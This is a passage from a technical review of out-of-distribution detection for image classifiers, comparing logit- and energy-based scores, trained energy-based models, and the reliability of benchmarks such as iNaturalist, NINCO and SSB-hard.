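Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how far the largest logit stands above the others. They observed that ID and OOD images often have similar average logits, but that ID images tend to have a higher largest logit and lower values for the rest. A sum over labels adds these two signals with the wrong sign for the second, whereas a difference uses both. Their score, LogitGap, sorts the logits as z_1 ≥ z_2 ≥ … ≥ z_K and computes

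LogitGap = z_1 − (average of z_2 to z_N)

A high value means the input looks ID. N is a number of labels, by default 20% of the total. Liang and colleagues leave out the lowest logits because their values overlap strongly between ID and OOD images and add noise. They can also choose N using at most 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples made from them.

Leaving out the lowest logits is essential if the average logit is constant. With N = K, the formula reduces to

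LogitGap = K/(K − 1) × (−E_min − average logit)

If the average logit is the same for every input, this ranks inputs exactly as the minimum energy does. In such a network, any improvement must come from choosing a smaller N.

Like the MSP, LogitGap does not change when all the logits of an input rise by the same amount. The logits (9, 2, 1) and (4, −3, −4) both give a gap of 7.5 when N = 3. But LogitGap keeps growing as the classifier becomes more certain, whereas the MSP levels off. Doubling the logits from (9, 2, 1) to (18, 4, 2) doubles the gap to 15, while the MSP rises only from 0.9988 to almost exactly 1.

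Liang and colleagues also prove that LogitGap's FPR is no higher than the MSP's if the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 labels. The theorem does not apply at the usual temperature of 1, so the evidence for LogitGap there is experimental.

Most of their tests use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text and can classify images by comparing them with label names. With ImageNet as the ID data, the average AUROC over three OOD sets was 74.80% for the free energy, 76.96% for the minimum energy, 77.15% for the MSP and 79.23% for LogitGap.

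They also tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, where the free energy and the minimum energy had almost the same FPR95, at 48.25% and 48.23%. LogitGap reduced it to 34.91%, but the MSP's was already 37.17%. The MSP therefore did better than the free energy here, whereas the free energy had a much lower FPR95 than the MSP in Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. However, the two tests used different networks and shared only three of their six OOD sets.

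### When some labels have larger logits than others

A minimum over labels includes any offset in the energy of the winning label. Suppose a typical photograph of a truck has an energy of −12 and one of a deer has −8. An OOD image that weakly resembles a truck may have an energy of −9, and the detector will rate it as more ID than the typical deer. *Standardized Max Logits* (2021) describes this problem in detecting unexpected objects on roads, where the largest logit has a different range for each predicted class.

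Summing over the labels does little to stop a single threshold from accepting different shares of in-distribution (ID) images for different predicted labels, because the free energy is close to the minimum energy whenever one label dominates the sum. Guarrera and colleagues set a single threshold to accept 95% of all ID images for an ImageNet classifier. With the minimum energy, the share accepted ranged from 72.9% to 100%, depending on the predicted label. With the free energy, the range was slightly wider, from 69.7% to 100%.

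Setting a separate threshold for each predicted label narrowed the minimum energy's range to 90.0–94.9%. In one CIFAR-10 network, the range shrank from 91.2–97.5% to 94.9–95.0%. The rates would probably vary more in use. With about 1,000 test images per label, chance alone should make them differ by more than half a percentage point, so the same images seem to have been used both to set the thresholds and to measure the result.

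Using a separate threshold for each label makes false alarms more even across labels, but it did not generally improve detection. Guarrera and colleagues measured the average share of OOD images that the minimum-energy test accepted in seven networks. Separate thresholds lowered this share in the two CIFAR-100 networks, from 73% to 71% and from 72% to 69%. They made no difference in two other networks and raised the share in the remaining three, with the largest rise, from 57% to 65%, for ImageNet. A label whose ID images tend to have high energy needs a lenient threshold, which also lets through more of the OOD images that receive that label. Thresholds for rare classes are also unreliable because they are set using only a few images.

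*TriScore* centres the logits by subtracting each label's average ID logit, μ_k, before computing the free energy. Centring did not help by itself. On ordinary OOD images, average AUROC was 81.27% with centring and 81.82% without it. On images altered to make the classifier fail, it was 60.77% with centring and 60.97% without. *TriScore* therefore recommends the centred energy only as one part of a combined detector.

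A likely reason is that μ_k averages over images of every class. With 1,000 equally common classes, 99.9% of those images do not belong to class k, so μ_k mostly measures label k's logit on images where k is the wrong label. But the unfair comparison between trucks and deer comes from the size of each label's logit when it is the largest.

In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) found that correcting offsets can help when they are large. They studied networks that learn groups of classes one after another, where the logits of older classes shrink as the network trains on new ones. In one CIFAR-10 network that learned two classes at a time, the average free energy of images from the first pair rose from about −18 to −6, while OOD images had energies between about −8 and −6. The AUROC for the first pair fell by 35 percentage points, although the network still classified images from that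 pair well.

Their correction combines a sum with a minimum. It computes a free energy for each group from that group's labels alone, then adjusts these energies so that their typical value and spread on each group's own ID images are similar across groups. The final score is based on the lowest adjusted energy.

For example, suppose ID images from an old group typically have an energy of −6 for that group, and ID images from a new group typically have an energy of −18 for the new group. Subtracting 12 from every old-group energy makes the two groups comparable.

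| Image | Old group | New group | Lowest energy before correction | Lowest energy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, from the old group | −6 | −2 | −6 | −18 |
| OOD | −3 | −7 | −7 | −15 |

The correction makes the ID image's energy lower than the OOD image's, when before it was higher. Subtracting 12 from both final scores would not change their order, so the correction has to come before the minimum.

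ElAraby and colleagues found that the full correction raised average AUROC by 3.1 percentage points over the ordinary free energy. Adjusting only the spread of each group, without aligning the typical values, lowered it by 3.6 points. The gains were largest where the logits of older classes had shrunk most, and smaller for training methods that already balance old and new logits.

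## Does training the energy on the images themselves help? MNIST against Fashion-MNIST and beyond

The scores compared so far come from networks trained to classify images, and that training never raises the energy of an image that belongs to no class. We can instead train the energy on the images themselves, so that it is low for images like the training data and high for everything else. If a good detector needs an estimate of density, such a model should do better than a classifier. The results are mixed, and many come from one pair of small datasets.

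### Why the direction of the test matters

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST make a convenient pair. Their images have the same size and format, so a detector cannot use resolution or colour to tell them apart. The two sets also share no classes, which makes a digit clearly OOD for a classifier of clothes.

An MNIST digit is a thin bright stroke on a black background, while a shirt or a bag in Fashion-MNIST usually fills more of the frame and has many shades of grey. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST therefore has to reject images simpler than its training data, and a model trained on MNIST has to reject more complicated ones.

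*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2018) studied generative models, which learn the distribution of the images instead of their labels and can compute the density, or likelihood, of a given image. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than clothes. Models trained on CIFAR-10 also gave the house numbers of SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Grathwohl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN for Glow, a model that turns noise into images through reversible steps and so can compute exact likelihoods. This AUROC means that in 95% of pairs of one house number and one CIFAR-10 photograph, the house number had the higher likelihood.

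OOD images can get a higher density than a model's own data even when the model describes that data perfectly. Suppose a model treats the 784 pixels of an image as independent, each with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, its log density is minus half the sum of the squared pixel values, which averages −392 for the model's own samples. For OOD images with the same mean but a variance of ½, it averages −196, so they get a much higher density. If the two variances are swapped, the averages are −392 for the model's own samples and −784 for the OOD images, so the model ranks them correctly.

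Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, list the main explanations that researchers have since offered for real models:

- Background pixels have a large effect on the likelihood (Ren and colleagues, 2019).
- Simple images get high likelihoods because they are simple (Serrà and colleagues, 2020).
- The images with the highest density are not typical samples (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, among others). In the Gaussian example, a completely uniform image with every pixel at 0 has a log density 392 above the average sample, but the model would practically never produce it.
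- Flow models such as Glow learn low-level properties, such as smoothness, that most natural images share (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2020, and Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2020).

These explanations are compatible, and each suggests a different correction. Elflein's thesis *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) describes several of these corrections. Ren and colleagues divide the likelihood by that of a second model, Serrà and colleagues correct for an estimate of the image's complexity, and Nalisnick and colleagues test whether a likelihood is typical rather than high. The density view of classifier energies assumes that a high density is enough to make an input look in-distribution, and all three corrections do without this assumption.

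### How an energy-based model learns from images

An energy-based model (EBM) defines the density of an image as exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z makes the total equal to 1. To fit the model, one raises the likelihood of the training images. The gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights θ is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = (average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over samples x′ from the model) − ∂E(x)/∂θ

The first term raises the energy of images to which the model currently assigns high probability, and the second lowers the energy of the training image x. Without the first term, the network could reduce the loss by lowering the energy of every image.

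Suppose that only three images exist, A, B and C, and that the training data contain A and B equally often but never C. An untrained model gives all three an energy of 0 and therefore a probability of 1/3. If training adjusts the three energies directly, a step of size η changes each energy by η times the difference between the model's probability for that image and the image's share of the data. The energies of A and B fall by η/6, and that of C rises by η/3. The changes stop only when the model's probabilities match the data.

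With this training, shifting the energy of one image changes the density and therefore the loss, so the objection to treating an ordinary classifier's energy as a measure of density no longer applies. Only adding the same constant to every image's energy leaves the loss unchanged.

Real images are too numerous to list, so the training program has to produce samples from the model. It usually repeats these steps:

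1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Take a batch of starting images, mostly from a store of earlier samples and occasionally from random noise.
3. Change the pixels of the starting images a little at a time in the direction that lowers their energy, adding some random noise at each step. This procedure is Langevin sampling.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the energy of the training images and raise the energy of the samples.
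5. Put the samples back in the store.

Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step of an ordinary classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues used 20 sampling steps per weight update, but their training still regularly diverged, and they had to restart the runs with lower learning rates or more sampling steps.

### Results on the pair

The classifiers in the table below learned only from labels, while the EBMs learned by the procedure above or a variant of it. *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine* (Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier's free energy. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, tested three classifier scores. The EBM results come from *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (Kim and Ye, 2022) and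 *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026).

| Training data | OOD data | Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifiers** | | | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Free energy (Tonin and colleagues) | 78.05% | 75.97% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST and NotMNIST, averaged | Minimum energy (Yang and colleagues) | 92.5% | |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST and NotMNIST, averaged | Free energy (Yang and colleagues) | 90.8% | |
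| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST and NotMNIST, averaged | MSP, for comparison (Yang and colleagues) | 91.5% | |
| **Trained EBMs** | | | | |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Energy, usual short sampling (Kim and Ye) | | 97.73% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | Energy, improved training (Kim and Ye) | | 2.18% |
| MNIST | Not named | Energy, best cases (Zemouri) | 96.80–98.35% | 1.21–15.75% |

NotMNIST consists of letters in many typefaces. Yang and colleagues average the results on NotMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the minimum energy's 92.5% covers both letters and clothes. That figure comes from a single training run, so its lead of 1.7 points over the free energy may be chance. The minimum energy has no separate result in the other direction.

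The classifier trained on clothes wrongly accepted about three quarters of the digits at the threshold that accepted 95% of clothes, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across the ten training runs. The AUROC was still well above 50%, so digits usually had higher energy than clothes. If the classifier's energy followed the density that Nalisnick and colleagues' models learned, digits would usually have lower energy than clothes.

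Training the energy on the images did not help by itself. With the usual sampling method, Kim and Ye's EBM accepted nearly all the digits, a larger share than Tonin and colleagues' classifier did, although the two studies used different networks. Only the improved training reduced the error to about 2%.

That last figure is probably too favorable. Kim and Ye chose their models using validation images from MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, so digits were not a completely unknown kind of input. On NotMNIST, which they did not use to choose models, the improvement was smaller, from 12.27% to 7.04%. Zemouri reports the best figures reached during training. Because Zemouri does not name the OOD dataset, we cannot tell from these figures how well the model separates digits from clothes.

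Tonin and colleagues obtained an even better result with a reconstruction error, which they call an energy. Their network compresses an image into a feature vector, and the score measures how much of that vector lies outside a small set of directions learned from clothes. Training does not raise the energy of sampled images. On digits, the method reached an AUROC of 99.70% and an FPR95 of 0.38%. A variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to compress and reconstruct images, reached an AUROC of 99.36% with its own reconstruction error as the score. Neither method uses labels, and neither score estimates the density.

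### Why the usual training misplaces the energy

Kim and Ye trace the EBM's failure to the sampling in step 3. In their one-dimensional example, the data form two equally common clusters, centred at −0.5 and 0.5. Samples from the trained EBM matched the data closely, so training had nothing left to correct. But the model assigned a much lower density to one cluster than to the other, and it assigned a large part of the region outside the data a higher density than that cluster.

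The first cause is that the sampler takes too few steps. Each sample moves downhill into the nearest valley of the energy and stays there. The number of samples in a valley depends on how many starting points lead to it, not on how much probability the model assigns to it. If there are two valleys and half the starting points lead to each, each gets half the samples, even when one is far deeper. The store of earlier samples does not solve this, because a sample taken from one valley stays there.

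This leaves the energy of many images unconstrained. In high dimensions, almost all random starting images lie in a thin shell, at nearly the same distance from the centre. Training has to create downhill paths from that shell to the data, but it may never produce samples away from those paths. If it doesn't, it won't raise the energy of OOD images there.

The second cause is that researchers speed up sampling by making the downhill steps large compared with the noise. If ρ is the ratio of the step size to the variance of the noise, a sampler that runs for long enough produces samples from a density proportional to exp(−ρE(x)), not exp(−E(x)). The samples then match the data when the model's density is proportional to

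p(x)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 10, an image that is 1,000 times as common as another gets a density only about twice as high. This flattening keeps the images in the same order, so it would not affect the AUROC by itself. But it makes the differences in energy small, and errors from short sampling can easily reverse them.

Kim and Ye's improved method replaces the random samples with points that move towards low energy but must stay a minimum distance apart. The points spread out over the regions where the model assigns high probability, and each gets a weight proportional to exp(−E). Training then raises the energy of any region with too much probability, even if few random samples would have reached it. On KMNIST, this reduced FPR95 from 50.56% to 1.84%. Both EBMs had an FPR95 of 0% on random noise, so a test on noise would not have revealed the problem.

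### What near-perfect separation means

If a detector separates clothes from digits, it responds to some difference between two very different kinds of image. That difference could be as simple as the amount of black background, and it may have nothing to do with the classes the network was trained on.

In Tonin and colleagues' results, success on one OOD set poorly predicts success on another. They use two versions of the energy, the feature score alone and the feature score plus the pixel reconstruction error. The table compares both versions for a network trained on Fashion-MNIST. dSprites contains simple white shapes on black backgrounds.

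| OOD set | AUROC, feature error only | AUROC, feature and pixel error | AUROC, classifier's free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.70% | 69.44% | 78.05% |
| dSprites | 99.17% | 11.61% | 63.68% |
| SVHN | 95.61% | 99.59% | 94.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.70% | 99.76% | 90.60% |

The second version is almost perfect on photographs but much worse than guessing on dSprites. A likely reason is that simple shapes are easier to reconstruct than shirts. Glow similarly gives simple images high likelihoods. The classifier is also much worse on digits and shapes than on photographs, although garments don't look much like digits to a person.

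Success on MNIST doesn't carry over to other training data either. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 98.0% for near-OOD images with MNIST as the training data, but 66.5% with CIFAR-10 and 51.4% with CIFAR-100. They also think that gains on such saturated tests, say from 99.2% to 99.4%, are no longer valuable.

Poor results are more informative, because telling shirts from handwritten digits requires little understanding of either. The classifier's 78% is one such result. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that the general look of an image affects a classifier's energy less than one might expect. When they trained a network on six of the ten digits, the minimum energy detected the other four with an AUROC of 98.0%, averaged over five choices of the six. That is higher than the 92.5% for letters and clothes, even though unseen digits look much more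 like the training images. The comparison is rough because the networks had different numbers of classes, but it fits the idea that classifiers ignore properties that all their classes share.

### An energy trained for both tasks on CIFAR-10

Grathwohl and colleagues' model, JEM, adds the EBM loss to the usual classification loss, so the same logits have to predict the label and produce a sensible density. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same type of network trained without the EBM loss.

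JEM's density separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN less well than the free energy of Liu and colleagues' plain classifier did. Those results came from separate studies, but Grathwohl and colleagues also compared several scores within one study, and the result is consistent with this. IGEBM is an earlier EBM by Du and Mordatch, trained without the classification loss.

| OOD set | Glow, density | IGEBM, density | JEM, density | JEM, MSP | Ordinary classifier, MSP |
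|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 5% | 63% | 67% | 89% | 93% |
| Blended CIFAR-10 images | 51% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55% | 50% | 67% | 87% | 85% |
| CelebA (faces) | 57% | 70% | 75% | 79% | 62% |

Both EBMs avoid Glow's extreme failure on house numbers, but JEM's density is a worse detector than its MSP on all four sets. Both scores come from the same logits, so differences in architecture or training cannot explain the gap. The ordinary classifier's MSP also beats JEM's density on every set except CelebA.

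JEM's generated images help explain why. The 100 with the highest density were all cars. Within each class, the highest-density images had a centred object on a white background, and the lowest-density ones had colourful backgrounds such as forests. So the density depends on the class and on how simple the background is, even though JEM was trained with labels. On completely uniform images, JEM's density had an AUROC of 51%, no better than guessing, while the ordinary classifier's MSP reached 99%.

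Grathwohl and colleagues proposed a second score, which flags images where the log density has a steep slope. An image may have a high density but lie in such a small region that the model would hardly ever produce it. Changing its pixels slightly should then change the density sharply. For JEM, this score worked better than the density itself on all four sets, with AUROCs of 83%, 78%, 82% and 79% in the order of the table. For Glow, it reached 95% on house numbers but only 27% to 46% on the other three, so it does not work for every generative model.

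### When trained EBMs beat other models

Elflein and colleagues compared EBMs trained in three ways against flow models and against the free energy of an ordinary classifier. The first method uses the sampling procedure described above. The second, sliced score matching, fits the slope of the log density and needs no samples. The third, VERA, trains a separate network to produce the samples. The data included CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and two tables of numerical measurements.

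The measure was average precision, which summarises how many of the inputs ranked as most ID really are ID. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the relative numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so the figures are comparable only within a test. On average across the tests, the three kinds of EBM scored 63%, 36% and 55% higher, in relative terms, than the classifier's free energy. Compared with flow models, they scored 12% higher, 4% lower and 4% higher.

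Results differ widely from these averages depending on the kind of data. On one tabular dataset, the classifier's average precision was 33%, while the flow model and the sampling-trained EBM reached 99% and 98%. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, however, the classifier did best, with 63%. When the models were trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested with NotMNIST as the OOD data, the flow model reached 94%, the EBMs between 57% and 77%, and the classifier 51%. A flow model can therefore detect one OOD set of simple characters very well, despite the general problem with likelihoods. EBM results also varied greatly between runs. On SVHN, the sampling-trained EBM averaged 61%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

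Elflein and colleagues suspected that EBMs, like flow models, learn too much about low-level details and too little about what an image shows. They tested this by adding the classification loss, as in JEM. Average precision rose by 30% on average on real OOD data but fell by 12% on artificial inputs, such as noise and uniform images. Most of the gain came from Fashion-MNIST and the measurements. On CIFAR-10, two of the three kinds of EBM did worse.

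The fall on artificial inputs occurred because the more weight Elflein and colleagues gave to the classification loss, the faster the density rose with distance from the data. Hein and colleagues' theorem leads us to expect this behaviour from classifiers built from ReLU units. A classification loss can therefore add useful features while undoing part of what the EBM training was meant to achieve.

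Two other changes caused less harm. Elflein and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, then trained EBMs on its internal features instead of on the pixels. Average precision rose by 54% on real OOD images and by 11% on artificial ones. They also inserted narrow layers that compressed the network's features to a fifth of their size, which improved the detection of real OOD images for every training method. Both results support the view that a detector needs the right features more than an accurate density of pixels. But an EBM trained on a classifier's features cannot recover anything the classifier has discarded.

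### A large EBM on ImageNet

Until recently, EBMs trained on their own samples worked only on small images. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues trained one on ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. A separate, fixed network first compresses each photograph from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, so sampling takes much less computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then computes energies at several depths and adds them up. During training, each sample takes 40 Langevin steps.

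They also added a penalty on the square of every energy, which keeps the values from drifting, and a loss that makes the network's features for real photographs resemble those of DINOv2. The model generates realistic images, and its energy can also serve as an OOD score without further training. Lee and colleagues compared it with three diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, using the error in a single step of noise removal as their score.

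| OOD set | Transformer EBM | DiT | SiT | SiT with DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.4% | 77.7% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Textures | 68.7% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 43.8% |
| Places365 | 63.6% | 66.9% | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 64.0% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| Average AUROC | 71.7% | 59.8% | 57.3% | 54.9% |

The EBM has the best average by a wide margin. The last column suggests that DINOv2's features alone don't explain the EBM's lead, since the diffusion model that used them did no better than the one that didn't. But a single step at one noise level is a weak way to use a diffusion model, so the comparison doesn't show that EBMs are the best generative detectors.

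These results are weaker than those of classifiers. On textures, Hendrycks and colleagues had already reached an AUROC of 87% with the largest logit of a ResNet-50, a much smaller and older network. The EBM reached only 68.7%, even though it can generate convincing photographs. Zemouri found a similar mismatch on MNIST, where the training stages that detected OOD images best were often not those that generated the best digits. A model's ability to generate realistic images is therefore a poor guide to how well its energy will detect OOD ones.

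For detection, Lee and colleagues used an energy for the image alone, without a label. They replaced the label with an empty one 15% of the time during training so that the network also learned this energy. Neither they nor the other EBM studies discussed here report results for the minimum over labels, min_y E(x,y), and Kim and Ye's and Zemouri's models have no labels to minimise over.

Finding the minimum would take much more computation than in a classifier. A classifier produces all its logits in one pass, but this network takes the label as an input, so each ImageNet photograph would require 1,000 passes, one per label.

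Energies are also hard to compare across labels. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that if a model learns a separate density for each class, each class has its own unknown constant Z. The energies of cats and trucks may then differ by an arbitrary amount, and the minimum would tend to come from the class with the lower level. Lee and colleagues' penalty on squared energies limits this offset. Shifting all the energies of one class by the same amount leaves the difference between real and generated images unchanged, but the penalty is smallest when the average energies of the real and generated images add up to zero. This should bring the classes to similar levels, though those levels would not reflect how common each class is. Whether the resulting minimum would detect OOD images better than the label-free energy is an open question.

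## How far does success on ImageNet against iNaturalist carry over?

Papers on OOD detection for ImageNet classifiers very often report a result on iNaturalist, and it is often one of their best. All the OOD images in this test are photographs of plants, so a high score shows that a detector can reject plants. We need other tests to find out whether it can reject an unfamiliar animal, a plate of food or a blank frame from a broken camera.

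### How Huang and Li built the test

Huang and Li published the list of the 110 plant species they picked by hand from iNaturalist. It includes dandelions, raspberries, avocados, poison oak, and several cacti and ferns.

Huang and Li added three other OOD sets, which many later papers also use. SUN is a collection of 130,519 photographs of scenes in 397 categories. They kept 50 categories that they judged not to overlap with ImageNet, mostly natural scenes such as forests and icebergs, and drew 10,000 images from them. They treated Places365, another collection of scenes, in the same way. They used all 5,640 images from Textures, which show patterns such as stripes and honeycombs.

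Huang and Li checked for overlap by comparing categories with ImageNet's classes. This doesn't guarantee that each photograph is free of ImageNet objects, since a picture in the category "sky" may contain an airplane.

### Why plants may be easy to reject

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 breeds of dog but only a few plants. Leaves and grass appear in many of its photographs, but usually behind an animal, where they do little to distinguish breeds. On the familiarity view, a close-up of a fern should have high energy because it has no eyes, fur or wheels, and the network had little reason to learn what ferns look like. On the density view, it should also have high energy, because close-ups of ferns are rare in ImageNet. Success on iNaturalist therefore doesn't favour either view.

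*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tests detectors on 64 separate OOD classes, so results for plants can be compared with results for other classes. One of the networks was a transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the minimum energy accepted between 0% and 28% of the OOD plant images, depending on the plant. It accepted 99% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often classified as sea lions, 96% of the cat-faced spiders, which it classified as barn spiders, and 95% of the chicken quesadillas, which it mostly classified as burritos.

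Earlier training on the larger collection alone can't explain this contrast, because that collection has classes for both pitcher plants and fur seals. Animals aren't always hard to detect, either. The minimum energy test accepted only 10% of the Central American tapirs as in-distribution, and they have no close lookalike in ImageNet.

Whether plants are easy to detect also depends on the score. In Huang and Li's network, the free energy separated them from ImageNet with an AUROC of 88.5%, but the Mahalanobis distance reached only 46.3%, slightly worse than guessing. Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use CIFAR-10 to illustrate the opposite pattern, in which Gaussian models of the features are effective for far-OOD inputs and the free energy is effective for near-OOD ones. That pattern doesn't hold for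 these plants, which OpenOOD counts as far-OOD.

Plants also become harder to reject as a classifier learns more classes. Huang and Li trained networks on between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 images per class. The MSP accepted 21.0% of the plants with 50 classes and 63.4% with 1,000. With more classes, a plant is more likely to resemble one of them. But similar classes also split the probability of an ordinary ID photograph more often, which hurts the MSP in particular, so the minimum energy might degrade less.

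### One network on five test sets

Liang and colleagues report results for a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist and four other sets. OpenImage-O contains varied photographs that human labellers judged OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 64 classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes that are close to ImageNet's in the tree of categories.

| OOD set | AUROC, minimum energy | AUROC, free energy | FPR95, minimum energy | FPR95, free energy |
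|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 91.16% | 90.63% | 30.59% | 31.33% |
| OpenImage-O | 89.17% | 89.06% | 37.88% | 38.07% |
| Textures | 88.39% | 88.70% | 46.12% | 45.77% |
| NINCO | 80.41% | 79.70% | 59.49% | 60.61% |
| SSB-hard | 72.51% | 72.08% | 76.19% | 76.53% |

The OOD set matters far more here than the choice of energy. The two energies never differ by more than 0.71 points of AUROC, while the minimum energy scores almost 19 points lower on SSB-hard than on iNaturalist. It wrongly orders about one in eleven pairs of in-distribution and OOD images on iNaturalist, and more than one in four on SSB-hard.

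When averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups, the AUROCs match those of Zhang and colleagues, who treat OOD inputs as the positive class. The FPR95 figures probably follow the same convention. If so, 30.59% is the share of ImageNet photographs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the plants, not the share of plants it misses.

Huang and Li report the share of OOD images that are accepted. In their network, which was larger than a ResNet-50, the free energy accepted 64.9% of the plants. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the same convention. For a ResNet-50 on NINCO, they report an FPR95, averaged over the 64 classes, of 74.3% for the minimum energy, 77.9% for the free energy and 72.4% for the MSP. The threshold behind these figures already flags 5% of ImageNet photographs by mistake, and a stricter one would catch more OOD images but also raise more false alarms.

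### Trained classes in the test images

Some of the apparent misses are correct decisions, because the images show ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets for ImageNet, excluding ones they found unclear, and counted how many showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes. Sometimes a whole category matches an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" in Places365 matches "hay". In other cases the category doesn't overlap with ImageNet, but a particular photograph includes an ImageNet object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

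The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. Let c be the share of test images that contain a trained class, A the AUROC on the images that are truly OOD, and B the AUROC on the contaminated ones. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − c) × A + c × B

If the contaminated images have the same energies as ordinary ImageNet photographs, B is 50%. Even a perfect detector, with A at 100%, then has a measured AUROC of 100% − c/2.

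| OOD set | Share of images with an ImageNet class | Highest AUROC if these score like ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% |
| Places365 selection | 59.5% | 70.3% |

iNaturalist is the cleanest of the sets they checked, which is a good reason to keep using it. It also means that part of the gap between iNaturalist and the other sets comes from faulty test images. On SSB-hard, a measured AUROC of 72.5% would correspond to 88.5% on the truly OOD images if B were 50%, which would make the set about as easy as Textures.

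That correction is probably too generous. In Huang and Li's test, the free energy had an AUROC of 81.4% on Places365, well above the limit of 70.3%. This can happen only if the network gives many of the contaminated images higher energy than ordinary ImageNet photographs. That is plausible, because the ImageNet object is often small or in the background. But the detector's AUROC then rises because it flags images as out-of-distribution even though they show classes the network was trained on.

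Contamination can also hide differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the ID images from their Places365 sample and retested a transformer. The share of accepted images fell by 19.6 percentage points for the MSP and by 26.3 for the Mahalanobis distance, so the faulty images had penalised the better detector more. One example shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The transformer recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, and the test counted this as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and rejected the picture, which the test counted as correct.

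The same problem affects Li and colleagues' result on the "striped" images in Textures, which they treated as OOD images with familiar features. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that these images often show a real zebra's stripes, so low energy is correct for those photographs.

### How Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned NINCO

For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses shown beside it to remind them which ImageNet classes might be present. They removed images in which an ImageNet class was even partly visible, images they couldn't decide on, and images that didn't show the OOD object, such as photographs of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images.

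They were just as strict about which classes to include. Each ImageNet class has several names, and an OOD class had to fall outside all of them. For example, one class is named both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The second name refers only to the Bornean species, but Sumatran orangutans still don't qualify as OOD because the first name covers them. Northern elephant seals do qualify, because they are not sea lions.

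NINCO contains no known ID objects, so contamination can't explain why the minimum energy does 11 points worse on it than on iNaturalist. The look-alike classes are a better explanation. But Bitterwolf and colleagues chose many of the classes to be challenging, so 743 misses per thousand is not an estimate of how often a detector would fail in ordinary use. They recommend reporting results for each class, because an average can hide a class that the detector nearly always accepts.

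### Do better scores on plants mean a better detector?

*MOS* introduced a detection method along with its test sets. The method sorts ImageNet's classes into eight groups, such as animals, artifacts and plants, and retrains the last layer with an extra "others" label in each group. It treats an image as OOD if "others" gets a high probability in every group. On iNaturalist, it reached an AUROC of 98.15% and accepted 9.3% of the plants. That AUROC is close to the 98.8% limit in the table above, so AUROC on iNaturalist leaves little room to rank the strongest detectors.

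When Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-50, it averaged 82.75% on a far-OOD group that includes the same plants, and 72.85% on near-OOD images. The minimum energy of an ordinary ResNet-50 did better on both groups. The nearly perfect result on plants evidently didn't carry over, but we can't say exactly why, because the networks and training differed between the two studies.

In more recent results, the ranking of scores changes between test sets even when the network stays the same. In 2025, Liang and colleagues compared four scores on CLIP, which needs no training on ImageNet's labels. They used a version of LogitGap that chooses the number of logits from a small sample of ID images.

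| Score | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, Textures | AUROC, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitGap | 94.89% | 85.68% | 76.51% |
| MSP | 94.39% | 85.84% | 73.59% |
| Minimum energy | 90.47% | 71.85% | 74.35% |
| Free energy | 87.08% | 66.08% | 72.04% |

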